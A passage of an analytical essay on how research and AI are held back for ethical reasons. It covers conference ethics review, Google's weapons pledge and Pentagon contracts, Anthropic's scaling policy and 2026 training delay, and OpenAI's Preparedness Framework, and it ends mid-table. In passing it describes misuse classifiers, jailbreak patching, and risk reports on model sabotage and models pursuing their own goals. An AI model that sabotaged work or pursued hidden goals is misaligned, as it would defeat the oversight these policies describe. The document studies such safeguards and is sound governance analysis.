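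The main reasons the researchers did little to foresee harm from their work were a lack of time and the lack of a method. One interviewee wanted to "keep going" and get results, and others said that universities reward the number of papers. An associate professor said that machine learning researchers could start a project and finish a paper within three months. Several interviewees wrongly relied on their institutional review board to foresee harm to society. Others thought that their good intentions made harm unlikely, or that their prototypes were too far from real use to matter, even though 18 of the 20 interviewees had already seen their work have unintended consequences.

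One interviewee had worked on a computer vision project that made it easier for the US National Security Agency to spy on people, and accepted this because "that is kind of why they were funding us". Better foresight would not have helped much, because the use that might trouble an ethics reviewer was the reason the project had funding.

Of the 13 researchers who said that unintended consequences had influenced their later decisions, three had ended a project or given up an idea. One of them changed research topics after strangers on Reddit raised a problem that the researcher had not thought of. Another recalled that an adviser had turned down an idea at the start of the doctorate because people could misuse it. Neither change was prompted by a conference reviewer. Twenty interviews are too few to estimate how often this happens, but these two cases suggest that a supervisor or the public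 can sometimes get a researcher to change course, which an ethics flag seldom seems to do.

### Security research, where the study itself can do harm

Late review is a more serious problem at computer security conferences, because researchers often experiment on systems that other people are using. In one case, researchers at the University of Minnesota deliberately submitted flawed code to Linux, a widely used operating system, without its developers' consent. A leading conference accepted their paper in 2021. Reviewers could object to such a study only after the researchers had imposed on the developers.

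*Reflection, Education, Consistency* (Hantke, Mrowczynski et al., 2026) examines 99 calls for papers from the four leading security and privacy conferences and reports interviews with 20 researchers, half of them senior. Two of the conferences set up ethics committees in 2022, partly in response to the Linux affair, and a third has since done the same. As at AI conferences, reviewers flag papers and the committee questions the authors, but the committee can only make recommendations to the chairs.

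Most interviewees thought that conferences needed the right to reject papers. One former chair argued that without it, people who might want to act unethically would have no incentive to behave. A senior researcher said that questionable studies that were possible 15 years ago could not be done today. If that is right, the threat of rejection may have changed which projects people start, and comparing two manuscripts would not reveal that effect. But this is one person's impression, and attitudes outside the conferences changed over the same period.

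The threat of rejection is weaker when conferences disagree. One interviewee had seen one of the four conferences reject a paper on ethical grounds and another accept it. Strict rules can also lead researchers to comply without reflecting. In 2025 USENIX Security, one of the four, required an ethics section and rejected more than 20% of submissions in the first round, mainly because the section was missing. More than half of the interviewees said that such sections helped them reflect, but two junior researchers admitted copying text from other papers or having an AI model write it.

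### Carrying flags over and reviewing earlier

Nishi and colleagues propose that authors who resubmit a paper should confidentially disclose any earlier ethics flag and say whether they changed the research or dispute the concern. An independent ethics reviewer at the new conference would examine the issue. The other reviewers would not learn where the paper had been submitted before or what scores it had received, and the new conference would not have to follow the earlier verdict.

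This would deal directly with the dropped concessions, because authors could no longer count on new reviewers missing the problem. It would also carry over many mistaken flags. A sensible compromise would be to carry over only flags that an ethics reviewer had confirmed, but conferences would then need to review more of the papers they reject. NeurIPS did this in 2021 with 265 flagged papers, but ICLR now has more than four times as many. Enforcement would also be uneven, because anyone can look up an old ICLR review, while NeurIPS keeps most reviews of rejected papers private. Authors could still post the work online or send it to a venue without such a rule. Even if the rule worked perfectly, it would apply to finished research and so be more likely to add safeguards than to redirect projects.

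Their other main proposal is an early ethics submission, which authors would have to complete before submitting a full paper. Reviewers could then question the plan for collecting data while the authors could still change it. Bernstein and colleagues made the same case for Stanford's review of grant proposals. *Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers* (Barnett, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) suggests that conferences could collect ethics statements with the abstract, a week before the paper is due. That might improve the statement, but it would come much too late to change the experiments.

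Voluntary advice is unlikely to be enough. Two senior researchers told Hantke and colleagues about a service that had offered early ethics guidance to people writing security papers. It closed because few people used it, and because those with the most serious problems may not have realised they needed advice. A compulsory step would reach them, but it would add a lot of work and delay. Three junior interviewees wanted to consult ethics committees about their ideas in advance, while at least four senior ones thought the committees lacked the capacity. ICLR alone has received nearly 48,000 submissions in six years, and it would also have to read plans that never became papers. Researchers may be reluctant to reveal an idea before publication, and in a field where a paper can take three months, waiting for a slow committee could take as long as the work itself.

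Conferences could begin with the studies most likely to do harm before publication, such as those that collect personal data or test attacks on live systems. Researchers working on a mathematical proof would not have to wait, and the organisers could compare projects in the scheme with similar ones outside it. As another inexpensive step, Do and colleagues suggest that conferences publish reports by researchers who changed or cancelled a project after discovering an unexpected harm. Other researchers could learn from these reports, which would also publicly record some of the abandoned projects missing from the ICLR study.

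## Google's ethics council and its pledge not to build weapons

Unlike a conference reviewer, who sees a system after it has been built, a company can decide in advance not to build it. In June 2018 Google published a list of uses, including weapons, for which it would not design or deploy AI. The list restricted AI by its purpose, whereas Anthropic's pledge to pause training depended on what a model could do. Google kept the list for more than six years before deleting it.

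### The protest over Project Maven

Project Maven was a Pentagon pilot programme that used AI, some of it from Google, to interpret drone video. The New York Times reported in 2018 that the results could help the military aim drone strikes. That spring, more than 3,100 Google employees signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to pull out of the project and announce that the company would not "ever build warfare technology".

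In their letter, the employees anticipated the objection that other firms would do the work anyway. They wrote that the involvement of Microsoft and Amazon "doesn't make this any less risky for Google", given its history, its motto and its reach into people's lives (quoted in Common Dreams, 2018). Their argument concerned what Google should take part in, so it applied even if Maven would continue without the company.

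Some employees resigned. Asaro, writing in support of the protest in May, cites a report of more than a dozen resignations, while Kelleher's *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (2018) puts the number in the dozens. The protest, rather than the pledge, ended Google's work on Maven. Google confirmed after the resignations that it would not renew the contract, and published its AI Principles days later, according to CBS News' *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance*.

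### What Google promised

The principles set seven objectives, such as avoiding unfair bias and testing for safety. Google also listed four kinds of application that it would not pursue:

- technologies likely to cause overall harm, unless the benefits substantially outweighed the risks
- weapons, and other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people or directly facilitate injury
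- surveillance that violated "internationally accepted norms"
- technologies whose purpose contravened widely accepted principles of international law and human rights

In the same post, Pichai wrote that Google would continue to work with armed forces on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. This fell short of the ban on all warfare technology that the employees had asked for. It isn't clear whether the pledge ruled out Maven. Software that labels objects in drone footage does not itself injure anyone, but an officer may use the labels to choose a target. Google would have had to decide whether that counted as directly facilitating injury.

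### Who reviewed projects

Any employee could ask for a review of a product, paper or partnership. A central team, which included social scientists, ethicists, human rights specialists and lawyers, also searched upcoming research and customer deals for risky cases. The team compared each project with the principles and earlier decisions, then suggested changes. The hardest cases went to a council of senior executives, which could "significantly change or stop the project", according to Google's *AI Principles 2020 Progress update* (2020).

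Google Cloud, which sells computing services to other organisations, had its own committee for custom AI deals. According to Google's *2021 AI Principles Progress Update* (2021), the committee's four senior members all had to agree, so any one of them could hold up a sale.

In the first six months, reviewers considered more than 100 cases and found that most already fitted the principles. The table shows what happened in some of the others.

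| Project | What Google did | Level of effect | Evidence from outside Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research on reading speech from lip movements | Described its benefits and limits more clearly | Wording | None |
| Software that imitates voices | Published a paper but withheld the code and models | Safeguards | None |
| Ways to fool detectors of faked video | Published a paper but withheld the model | Safeguards | None on the decision |
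| General-purpose facial recognition service | Did not offer it; later sold a tool that recognises celebrities | Project | A non-profit assessed the celebrity tool |
| AI for judging who should get a loan | Rejected a product in 2019 and paused custom work in 2020 | Project | Press interviews with company officials |
| New features for analysing emotions | Blocked them | Project | Press interviews with company officials |

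The facial recognition decision resembles the choice facing the invented university group with its street-camera software. Google restricted its celebrity tool to vetted media companies, and customers could not add faces to the list. Such a tool cannot identify an ordinary passer-by, so it is a different project rather than the same one with more safeguards. Google still offered facial recognition on its Nest Hub Max, a screen for the home with a built-in camera, which could recognise household members who had switched the feature on.

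Most of the evidence comes from Google, which chose the examples and didn't say how many projects it had refused in total. The non-profit Business for Social Responsibility examined the celebrity tool and warned that customers might repurpose it for surveillance, but Google had commissioned the assessment. A Reuters investigation carried by Claims Journal (2021) added that Google had blocked emotion features and that Google Cloud had turned away a financial firm in September 2020 after weeks of discussion. Reuters relied on interviews with the ethics chiefs of Google, Microsoft and IBM, so its report provided new detail more than independent confirmation.

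A review also can't affect projects that are never submitted to it. Google confirmed in December 2018 that Project Dragonfly, its effort to build a censored search engine for China, had not gone through the new review process, Pulse Live Kenya reported. The American panel for dangerous virus research had a similar weakness because it reviewed only the proposals that funders chose to send.

### A council that never met

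Google had planned to add outside advice to these internal reviews. On 26 March 2019 it announced an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council of eight people, among them a philosopher, a privacy researcher and a former diplomat. Walker, Google's head of global affairs, wrote in *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (2019) that the council would meet four times that year to consider some of the hardest problems arising under the principles, and that Google would publish a summary of the discussions. The announcement did not require Google to follow the council's advice or to explain why if it did not.

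Google launched the council before settling what it would do. Walker told an audience in San Francisco that the company wanted to "see what agenda they want to set", according to The Japan Times (2019). But the computer scientist Joanna Bryson, a member of the council, recounts in *What We Lost When We Lost Google ATEAC* (2019) that she had been told its first job would be to spend a whole day looking for faults in a facial recognition policy Google had drafted. Vox's *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to outcry* (2019) lists military work among the subjects the council was meant to consider.

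The council failed because of disputes over its membership. Nearly 2,500 employees signed a petition to remove Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her views on LGBTQ people, immigration and the environment. Critics also objected to Dyan Gibbens, whose company developed autonomous systems for the defence industry. Google dissolved the council on 4 April, nine days after announcing it, and said the council could not function as intended "in the current environment".

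A clearer mandate might not have saved the council, since many employees would probably have objected to James whatever its powers. But Google had not explained how it chose the members or what they could change, so critics had little to judge except the names. Irina Raicu, an internet ethicist at Santa Clara University, made a similar point in MIT Technology Review's *Hey Google, sorry you lost your ethics council*. She also doubted that four meetings a year could affect the course of research. Sam Gregory of the human rights group Witness thought such a body needed "authority to say no to projects".

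Bryson's account gives some reason to think the council was more than publicity. The Google staff she had spoken to seemed deeply worried about facial recognition and wanted forceful criticism of their policy. The council never met, so nobody can know whether Google would have acted on such criticism.

### The deletion

On 4 February 2025 Google removed the list of AI applications it would not pursue. It explained in *Responsible AI* that AI had grown from a niche research topic into a general-purpose technology, that governments and international bodies had published common standards, and that there was a global competition for leadership in AI. Google wrote that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments sharing their values should work together to create AI that "supports national security".

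The last reason explains the deletion best. The spread of AI might justify revising the rules, but it doesn't show why a ban on weapons was no longer suitable. Google also did not claim that the new standards contained an equivalent ban.

Under the revised principles, Google said it would stay consistent with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, and consider whether benefits "substantially outweigh potential risks". It would also consider whether a customer needed custom development or could use widely available technology. Google kept both considerations, which call for judgement, from the 2018 document but dropped that document's flat exclusions.

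*Google Joins Other Tech Giants In Retreating From Human Rights Commitments* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2025) called the new reference to human rights "almost meaningless" compared with the old commitment. In *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025), the privacy group EPIC objected that Google was breaking a promise. The old wording was also vague, especially on surveillance, but employees could at least cite it when objecting to a particular contract.

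### The classified contract

Google's military work then grew quickly. According to The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon’s classified AI deal*, the Pentagon launched an AI service based on Google's Gemini models in December 2025. In March 2026 Google extended Gemini agents to the Pentagon's three million staff on unclassified systems. On 27 April more than 580 employees, including over 20 directors and vice presidents, asked Pichai to refuse classified work. Google signed a deal for classified work at four o'clock that afternoon, a person familiar with it told Bloomberg (*Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work*, 2026).

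Google confirmed the agreement but not its detailed terms. The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon* notes that the phrase "any lawful government purpose" came from one anonymous source. The reported contract also states that the system "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Experts told Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, that this language did not bind the Pentagon. One of them, the lawyer Charlie Bullock, read the terms as requiring Google to remove technical safeguards that prevented a lawful use. Google also cannot see what people ask its models on a classified network.

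The protest had less force than the one in 2018. By early May about a thousand people had signed the letter, and Google told staff that it "proudly" worked with the military. A former employee who had resigned over Maven told Nolan that layoffs had weakened workers' position and that Google had shut down many of the internal mailing lists workers had used to organise. Some people left instead. Collins (2026) reported a director's departure in June in *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass’*, and Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory, resigned in October.

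Liguori, who had worked on making electricity grids more efficient, said she no longer wanted to work for a company that was going to help kill people (Biddle, 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*). An engineer could refuse to join Maven because its use was known from the start. It is harder for people who improve a general-purpose model to separate their work from its military uses, because each customer decides what to do with the model.

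### Did the pledge change what Google built?

The clearest case of the pledge affecting military work came in October 2018, when Google declined to bid for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud-computing project worth up to $10 billion. Google said it could not be sure the work would fit its principles, but also that it lacked some of the required government certifications, so the pledge was probably one of two reasons for the decision.

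The pledge did not keep Google away from military customers for long. In 2021 Google and Amazon signed Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion agreement to supply cloud services to Israel's government. Google says the work is not directed at highly sensitive or classified military tasks relevant to weapons or intelligence. But according to Breese (2026), in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*, the contract prevented both companies from denying service to particular government bodies, and Biddle reports that it provides AI tools to Israel's military and leading arms manufacturers. In December 2022 Google also won a share of a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract. The pledge's ban on technologies whose principal purpose is injury does not clearly apply to general computing services, even if a soldier uses them to plan an attack.

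The refusals described above from Google's progress reports concerned bias, deception and privacy, not weapons. They show that the review process could change products, but they provide little evidence about the weapons pledge, whose main effect may have been to discourage Google staff from proposing bids for weapons work.

A contest in 2026 offers some support for that possibility. After dropping the pledge, Google entered a $100 million Pentagon competition to develop voice control for swarms of autonomous drones. Its proposal was among the successful ones, but the company withdrew on 11 February, officially citing a lack of resources. Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) reports, based on records its journalists reviewed, that the decision followed an internal ethics review. If the review was the real reason, Google could still refuse a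 weapons project without a public pledge. But the 2018 wording would have made it hard for the company to justify entering the competition at all.

### Who did the work instead

After Google left Maven, Palantir, a data-analysis company with many military customers, took over the work, according to The Next Web. Google's contract had been worth a few million dollars, and the programme later became far larger. Google's withdrawal may have delayed the programme or made the early software worse, but there is no good public evidence of either.

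JEDI also went ahead without Google at first. Microsoft won the contract in 2019, and the Pentagon cancelled it in 2021 after a long legal dispute with Amazon. Google was one of four companies that shared its successor, the $9 billion contract of 2022. Before Google left the drone contest, xAI, Palantir and OpenAI had advanced alongside it, according to BGR's *Google Stopped Its Campaign To Build America's Next-Gen Drone Swarms*. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Made Pitch in Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud* (2026) reported that Anthropic had also submitted a proposal.

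By April 2026 Google was among the companies replacing Anthropic as a supplier of AI models to the Pentagon. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for all lawful purposes, because it wanted limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and ordered the military and its contractors to stop using its products within six months. Anthropic challenged the order in court. OpenAI, xAI and Google accepted broader terms. On 1 May the Pentagon named eight companies with agreements covering classified networks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026).

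A supplier that refuses is easiest to replace when the customer is wealthy and several other firms can do the work. It may be harder when the main suppliers all hold back at the same time. Reuters found in 2021 that IBM had rejected a client's request for advanced facial recognition and that Microsoft had restricted software for imitating voices, while Google was limiting similar products. Reuters did not establish whether the customers found other suppliers.

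## Anthropic's pledge to pause training

In September 2023, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, pledged to stop training more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind. It dropped the commitment in February 2026 without having announced a pause under it. Nine months later, it delayed the training of its next model anyway.

### How the 2023 policy worked

Anthropic (2023) made the promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first frontier safety framework from any company. "Scaling" means training models with more computing power, which tends to make them more capable. The policy dealt only with catastrophes, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, that an AI model directly caused and that would not have happened without it. It worked in steps:

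1. Anthropic named capability thresholds, such as the ability to give real help to someone making a biological weapon.
2. It described the safeguards that a model would need at each threshold, both against misuse by customers and against theft of the model. It called these sets of safeguards AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-2 applied to its existing models, and ASL-3 was stricter.
3. It tested its models every three months, and also whenever the scale of training had grown fourfold.
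4. The tests were supposed to give early warning, with a margin equal to a sixfold increase in scale.
5. If a model was going to reach a threshold before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause training or hold back the release.

In its announcement, Anthropic wrote that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety work lagged. Unlike a conference review, this commitment could have prevented a model from being created. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic's statement welcoming the British government's interest in such policies, calls the commitment perhaps the most notable part of the policy.

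The rule was vaguest at the higher safety levels, where it would have mattered most, because a pause there would have depended on standards that did not yet exist. In 2023 Anthropic had not written the ASL-4 safeguards, but promised to do so before its models reached ASL-3. In March 2025 it dropped a related commitment to define the tests for each level by the time it had models at the level below.

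Anthropic (2026) admits to several lapses in the policy's first year. One round of tests was three days late. Some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities, and the tests in one field were not designed to show the sixfold margin. Anthropic judged that the lapses had posed minimal risk. In October 2024 it issued a second version of the policy, which extended the three-month interval to six months and dropped the fixed margin. It argued that the short interval had forced rushed work and that nobody could yet measure such a margin with confidence. Both reasons are credible, but the company had failed to follow its own rules and responded partly by relaxing them.

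### The exception for competitors

Anthropic's pledge included an exception from the start. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI, traces how a footnote about competitors grew. Under the 2023 version, Anthropic might loosen its own restrictions only in an "extreme emergency". Its example was a "clearly bad actor" scaling so recklessly that it would probably cause an imminent global catastrophe unless stopped, in a situation where AI itself would help with the defence.

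Under the second version, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer "will pass, or be on track to imminently pass" one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards, even if there was no bad actor or emergency. Anthropic said it would then invest significantly in making the case to the US government for regulation.

The second situation is close to normal in an industry where several companies are months apart. So from October 2024, the pledge firmly bound Anthropic only while its rivals were about as careful. But the opening of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) still describes "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Williams and Freund write that many people thought the pledge was binding and that Anthropic failed to correct them.

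### What the policy changed before 2026

The clearest result was ASL-3, which Anthropic activated for some models in May 2025. It was mainly meant to prevent people with modest resources and expertise from using Claude to make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic built classifiers, separate AI models that check a user's request and Claude's answer and block dangerous content. According to its plans, the classifier would rescore the answer as each piece appeared, so it could cut the answer off partway. Slower monitoring would look for anything the classifiers had missed, and staff would patch newly discovered jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's protections. Vetted users with a legitimate need could receive exemptions.

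This changed the safeguards, but the model underneath can still produce the information that the classifiers keep from customers. A thief could run a stolen copy without the classifiers, so ASL-3 also included measures against theft. Anthropic narrowed those measures in the same month. The earlier text had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state from the threats it covered, and the new one excluded all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic reasoned that the danger at this level came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which a jailbreak was more likely to cause than a theft.

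In its review of the policy's record, Anthropic (2026) said the policy had sped up work on these safeguards by making them a requirement for launching models. It named no model that it had postponed or abandoned. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether Anthropic would have built the classifiers without the policy. Some other companies have introduced similar classifiers, perhaps following Anthropic's example, or perhaps because any company with a capable model would have wanted them.

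OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted frameworks broadly similar to Anthropic's within months, and Williams and Freund count 11 companies that had followed Anthropic by early 2026. California, New York and the European Union now require the largest developers to publish such frameworks. Anthropic's policy has had considerable influence for a voluntary document, although a legal duty to publish a framework does not oblige a developer to pause training.

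### Version 3.0

On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the next threshold for AI research, the ability to do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. It added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it liked. Crossing the threshold would have obliged Anthropic to make an "affirmative case" that it had dealt with the risk of a model pursuing goals of its own. On 24 February Anthropic rewrote its policy, removing that threshold and the commitment to pause.

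| | Before | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards are not ready | Pause training or delay release, unless the exception applies | No general duty to pause |
| Next threshold for AI research | Doing an entry-level researcher's work | Compressing two years of AI progress into one |
| Protection against theft by states | Required at a later level | Recommended for the whole industry |
| Existing ASL-3 safeguards | Required | Still required |
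| Public reporting | Mainly on individual models | A risk report every three to six months |
| Future safety work | Outlined as higher ASLs | A public roadmap of goals that do not bind the company |

The timing looks bad because Anthropic raised the threshold just as its models approached it. Less was lost in practice than it appears from the table, because the company had already promised to publish reports on the risk of sabotage by its most capable models, and issued one for Opus 4.6. But it could no longer be held to its pledge to pause.

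The new risk reports cover the models Anthropic sells and some that it uses internally. In them, Anthropic must explain why it believes the benefits of continuing justify the risks. The chief executive and a designated safety officer make that judgement. If they rely heavily on the argument that competitors would create the danger anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a role in governing the company, must also approve the report. Anthropic must obtain outside review only if a report covers an extremely capable model and the public version omits important information.

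Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still requires delay in two situations, described in an appendix. In the first, Anthropic has a model that meets the new research threshold, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor is close. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has the risks under control, and it must match their standard before going on. Anthropic used to start from strict requirements that it could relax if others were careless, but it now starts from looser ones and tightens them if others are careful or far behind.

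Anthropic made three smaller revisions by the end of May. Version 3.1 clarified that the company could pause whenever it thought appropriate, even if the policy did not require it. Version 3.2 gave the trust power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers, and version 3.3 revised the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company finished one of the roadmap's projects, an automated system for finding jailbreaks, in October, almost three months early. Anthropic itself set the target for the system and judged whether it was met. The target was to match everything that participants in its bug bounty, which rewards outsiders for finding flaws, could find together.

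### The argument against pausing alone

Anthropic's main reason for the change was competition. It argued that the danger to society depends on what all the leading developers do. If one of them stops to improve its safeguards while the others continue, the least careful companies set the pace, and the one that stopped loses its ability to do useful safety research and influence the rest. A lone pause could therefore leave the world less safe than no pause. Google's employees had rejected this kind of reasoning in their 2018 protest, but Anthropic's argument is based only on the total risk.

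The argument depends on two assumptions. One is that Anthropic does more good by being at the front of the field than harm by speeding it up. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, defends this as a "race to the top", in which rivals copy good practices to compete for staff and customers. But Amodei (2026) admits in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that being ahead also accelerates the field, and that the race to the top works to some extent for a company that is not leading. Responding to this concession, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic draws its rivals into a race to build superintelligence as well as a race to be responsible, which is not worth it if even the best current safety practices are inadequate.

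The other assumption is that a pause would not change what rivals did. Williams and Freund think it might have. A company that gives up revenue to stop training sends a credible signal that it believes the danger is real, and this could have prompted governments or other companies to act. They argue that a report that finds the risk too high but justifies releasing the model anyway would not have the same effect. Nobody has tested this. Another problem with Anthropic's argument is that every leading company can make it about the others. They would then all continue, each believing that it would be wrong to stop first.

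Anthropic agrees that the remedy is regulation covering everyone. Williams and Freund replied in March that, by Anthropic's own logic, the company should have been campaigning harder for such rules. Amodei's November essay partly answers this criticism by outlining a federal law with compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and limits on the speed of development.

### The argument about costly thresholds

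The second reason concerned honesty. If a company must halt once it declares that a model has reached a threshold, it has a strong incentive to find that the model falls just short. Williams and Freund report both reasons and refer to a detailed defence of the new policy by Holden Karnofsky, who led its development.

The incentive mattered more because Anthropic found the thresholds much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were unclear, and the company has more powerful models by the time such studies finish. In these cases it applied the ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution, which it could afford to do, but a precautionary halt to all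 training would have been far more expensive.

This is a good argument against letting a company judge when its own penalty applies, but Anthropic could have asked an outside body to decide instead of removing the penalty. The American system for reviewing dangerous virus research had a similar flaw, which the government later tried to correct with audits. Williams and Freund complain that under version 3.0 Anthropic still largely grades "its own homework". They wanted more promises that did not depend on competitors, such as minimum staffing for safety work or board approval before the release of any model above a certain capability.

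Williams and Freund's final verdict is more favourable than their first reaction. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and the exception meant that it might not have had to. If Anthropic had left the pledge in place and then used the exception, it would have been tempted to claim that its models added little to the total risk even if they added a lot. Williams and Freund would rather a company admit its constraints than maintain a promise it will not honour. They worry most that others will copy the weaker commitments without the added reporting.

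### September to November 2026

On Saturday 12 September, Amodei published an essay arguing that the industry needed to slow down. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Elon Musk of SpaceXAI, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had all publicly endorsed it by that evening. For a few hours, the competition argument seemed weaker, because if the leading American developers slowed down together, none would need to fear losing its place to another.

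But they had not agreed on what slowing down meant, and nothing obliged them to do it. Amodei also argued that democracies could slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian countries, chiefly China. David Sacks, a former official in the Trump administration, dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, people would know that the essay was a bid to shape regulation in their favour or an election stunt.

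Anthropic did not take up the dare at first. It filed the documents for its stock market launch in October, and Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from them in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company would not slow down on its own and that its core business plan was to use AI to build better AI.

On 10 November Anthropic amended the filing to say that it had met its threshold for AI research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the company based this on its overall rate of progress and the models it expected to build, and did not think its newest released model met the threshold. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had examined the confidential version of Anthropic's August risk report and calculated from its figures that progress had accelerated by a factor of 1.97, just below the threshold of 2. METR also thought that the public version understated the acceleration.

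The announcement supports the argument about thresholds that carry heavy consequences. Anthropic declared this threshold met based on a forecast, before any single model had clearly reached it, and at a time when doing so no longer carried a duty to stop. The announcement also shows what the company gave up for that candour, since under the policy the declaration called for more security research, fuller records of AI development, closer testing of its models and further reports, but allowed training to continue.

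Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November. That day, Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) reported that the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning group, and its chair, Max Tegmark, had criticised the company for racing towards AI that can build itself.

### The delay

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November until at least January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his explanation. Anthropic had decided that the next generation of models needed better alignment and security than the company then had. A model is aligned if it reliably acts as its developers intend. Anthropic would use the extra six weeks or more mainly to protect the model from theft and improve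 its alignment. Amodei said that no accident or security breach had prompted the decision, and that the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January.

He described several other measures, which some news reports ran together with the delay:

- Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved the classifiers that detect misuse.
- It had limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring, according to Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*.
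- It was moving more than 100 people to safety and security work, including some of its most senior specialists in making models more capable, after moving dozens in the previous months.
- For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it would not use that model in research aimed at improving later ones.

*Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei called the 14-day wait an experiment that might grow longer and presented it as a first step towards a speed limit on AI that improves AI. The wait gives staff two weeks to find problems in a new model before it begins to influence its successors, but a study of biological risk can take months.

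The delay changes the project only slightly, since Anthropic still intends to build the model, but later and with better safeguards. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Investors do not seem to have minded. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) notes that the company's shares rose 15.9% that day, although share prices move for many reasons.

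Outsiders also could not tell from the announcement alone how much Anthropic had given up. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had just finished pretraining one set of models and would now use its computers for the later stages of training, as it might have done anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose such a public claim if it were false.

### What a pledge adds to a decision

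Six weeks is less than the usual gap between the companies, so Anthropic could delay without necessarily losing its place. Its rivals had also endorsed a slower pace, and OpenAI had paused some of its own training in August and September. The delay is therefore compatible with the argument Anthropic made in February, but it suggests that the argument was too broad. If a company can stop for six weeks alone, it could also promise in advance to do so under stated conditions, and version 3.0 contained no such promise.

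In November Anthropic believed that it had met a major threshold and that its security and alignment fell short of what the next models needed. The old pledge might have required a longer halt, lasting until the safeguards were ready. But the exception would probably have been available, since other companies were working on similar models. Nobody can say whether Anthropic would have stopped for longer, used the exception or found that it had not met the threshold.

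It is just as hard to say why Anthropic delayed when it did. Its staff had spent three years under a policy that treated safeguards as a condition of progress, which may have made a delay easier to accept. Sacks had challenged the company to act, and the Future of Life Institute had criticised it for racing ahead. Congress was preparing to regulate, and a company that asks for a legal limit on the pace of AI development is more persuasive if it has slowed down itself. Amodei's explanation of the delay mentions none of these pressures, but he presents the company's voluntary measures as showing that it believes in the law he proposes.

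With the pledge, Anthropic tried to decide in 2023 what it would do when a more capable model was within reach. It reopened the question as that point approached and stopping meant giving up more, much as Oppenheimer's committee might have done if it had seen the better bomb design. The delay shows that a company can hold back without a pledge. But Anthropic chose the delay's timing, its length and the standard for resuming, and it can change all three. Amodei still considers a general halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

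Outside evaluators, including METR, now work inside Anthropic with access like that of its employees. They may be able to establish whether pretraining really stopped and whether the safeguards had improved by the time it resumed.

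## OpenAI's danger threshold and its 2026 training pauses

In August 2026, OpenAI concluded that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might be skilled enough at hacking to fall under a company policy that called for halting development of dangerous models. Some work on Astra did stop, but OpenAI had already been pausing training because of a security incident. It released Astra on 3 September without having rewritten the policy.

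### High and Critical

The rule is part of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's frontier safety framework. OpenAI published the first version in December 2023. The second, dated 15 April 2025, was in force in summer 2026. In a separate May 2026 document on complying with Californian and European law, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

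The framework covers catastrophes of about the same scale as those in Anthropic's policy. OpenAI tracks three areas of ability that could lead to such a catastrophe and sets two thresholds for each.

| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats | Enables an expert to create a highly dangerous new threat, or does all the work without people |
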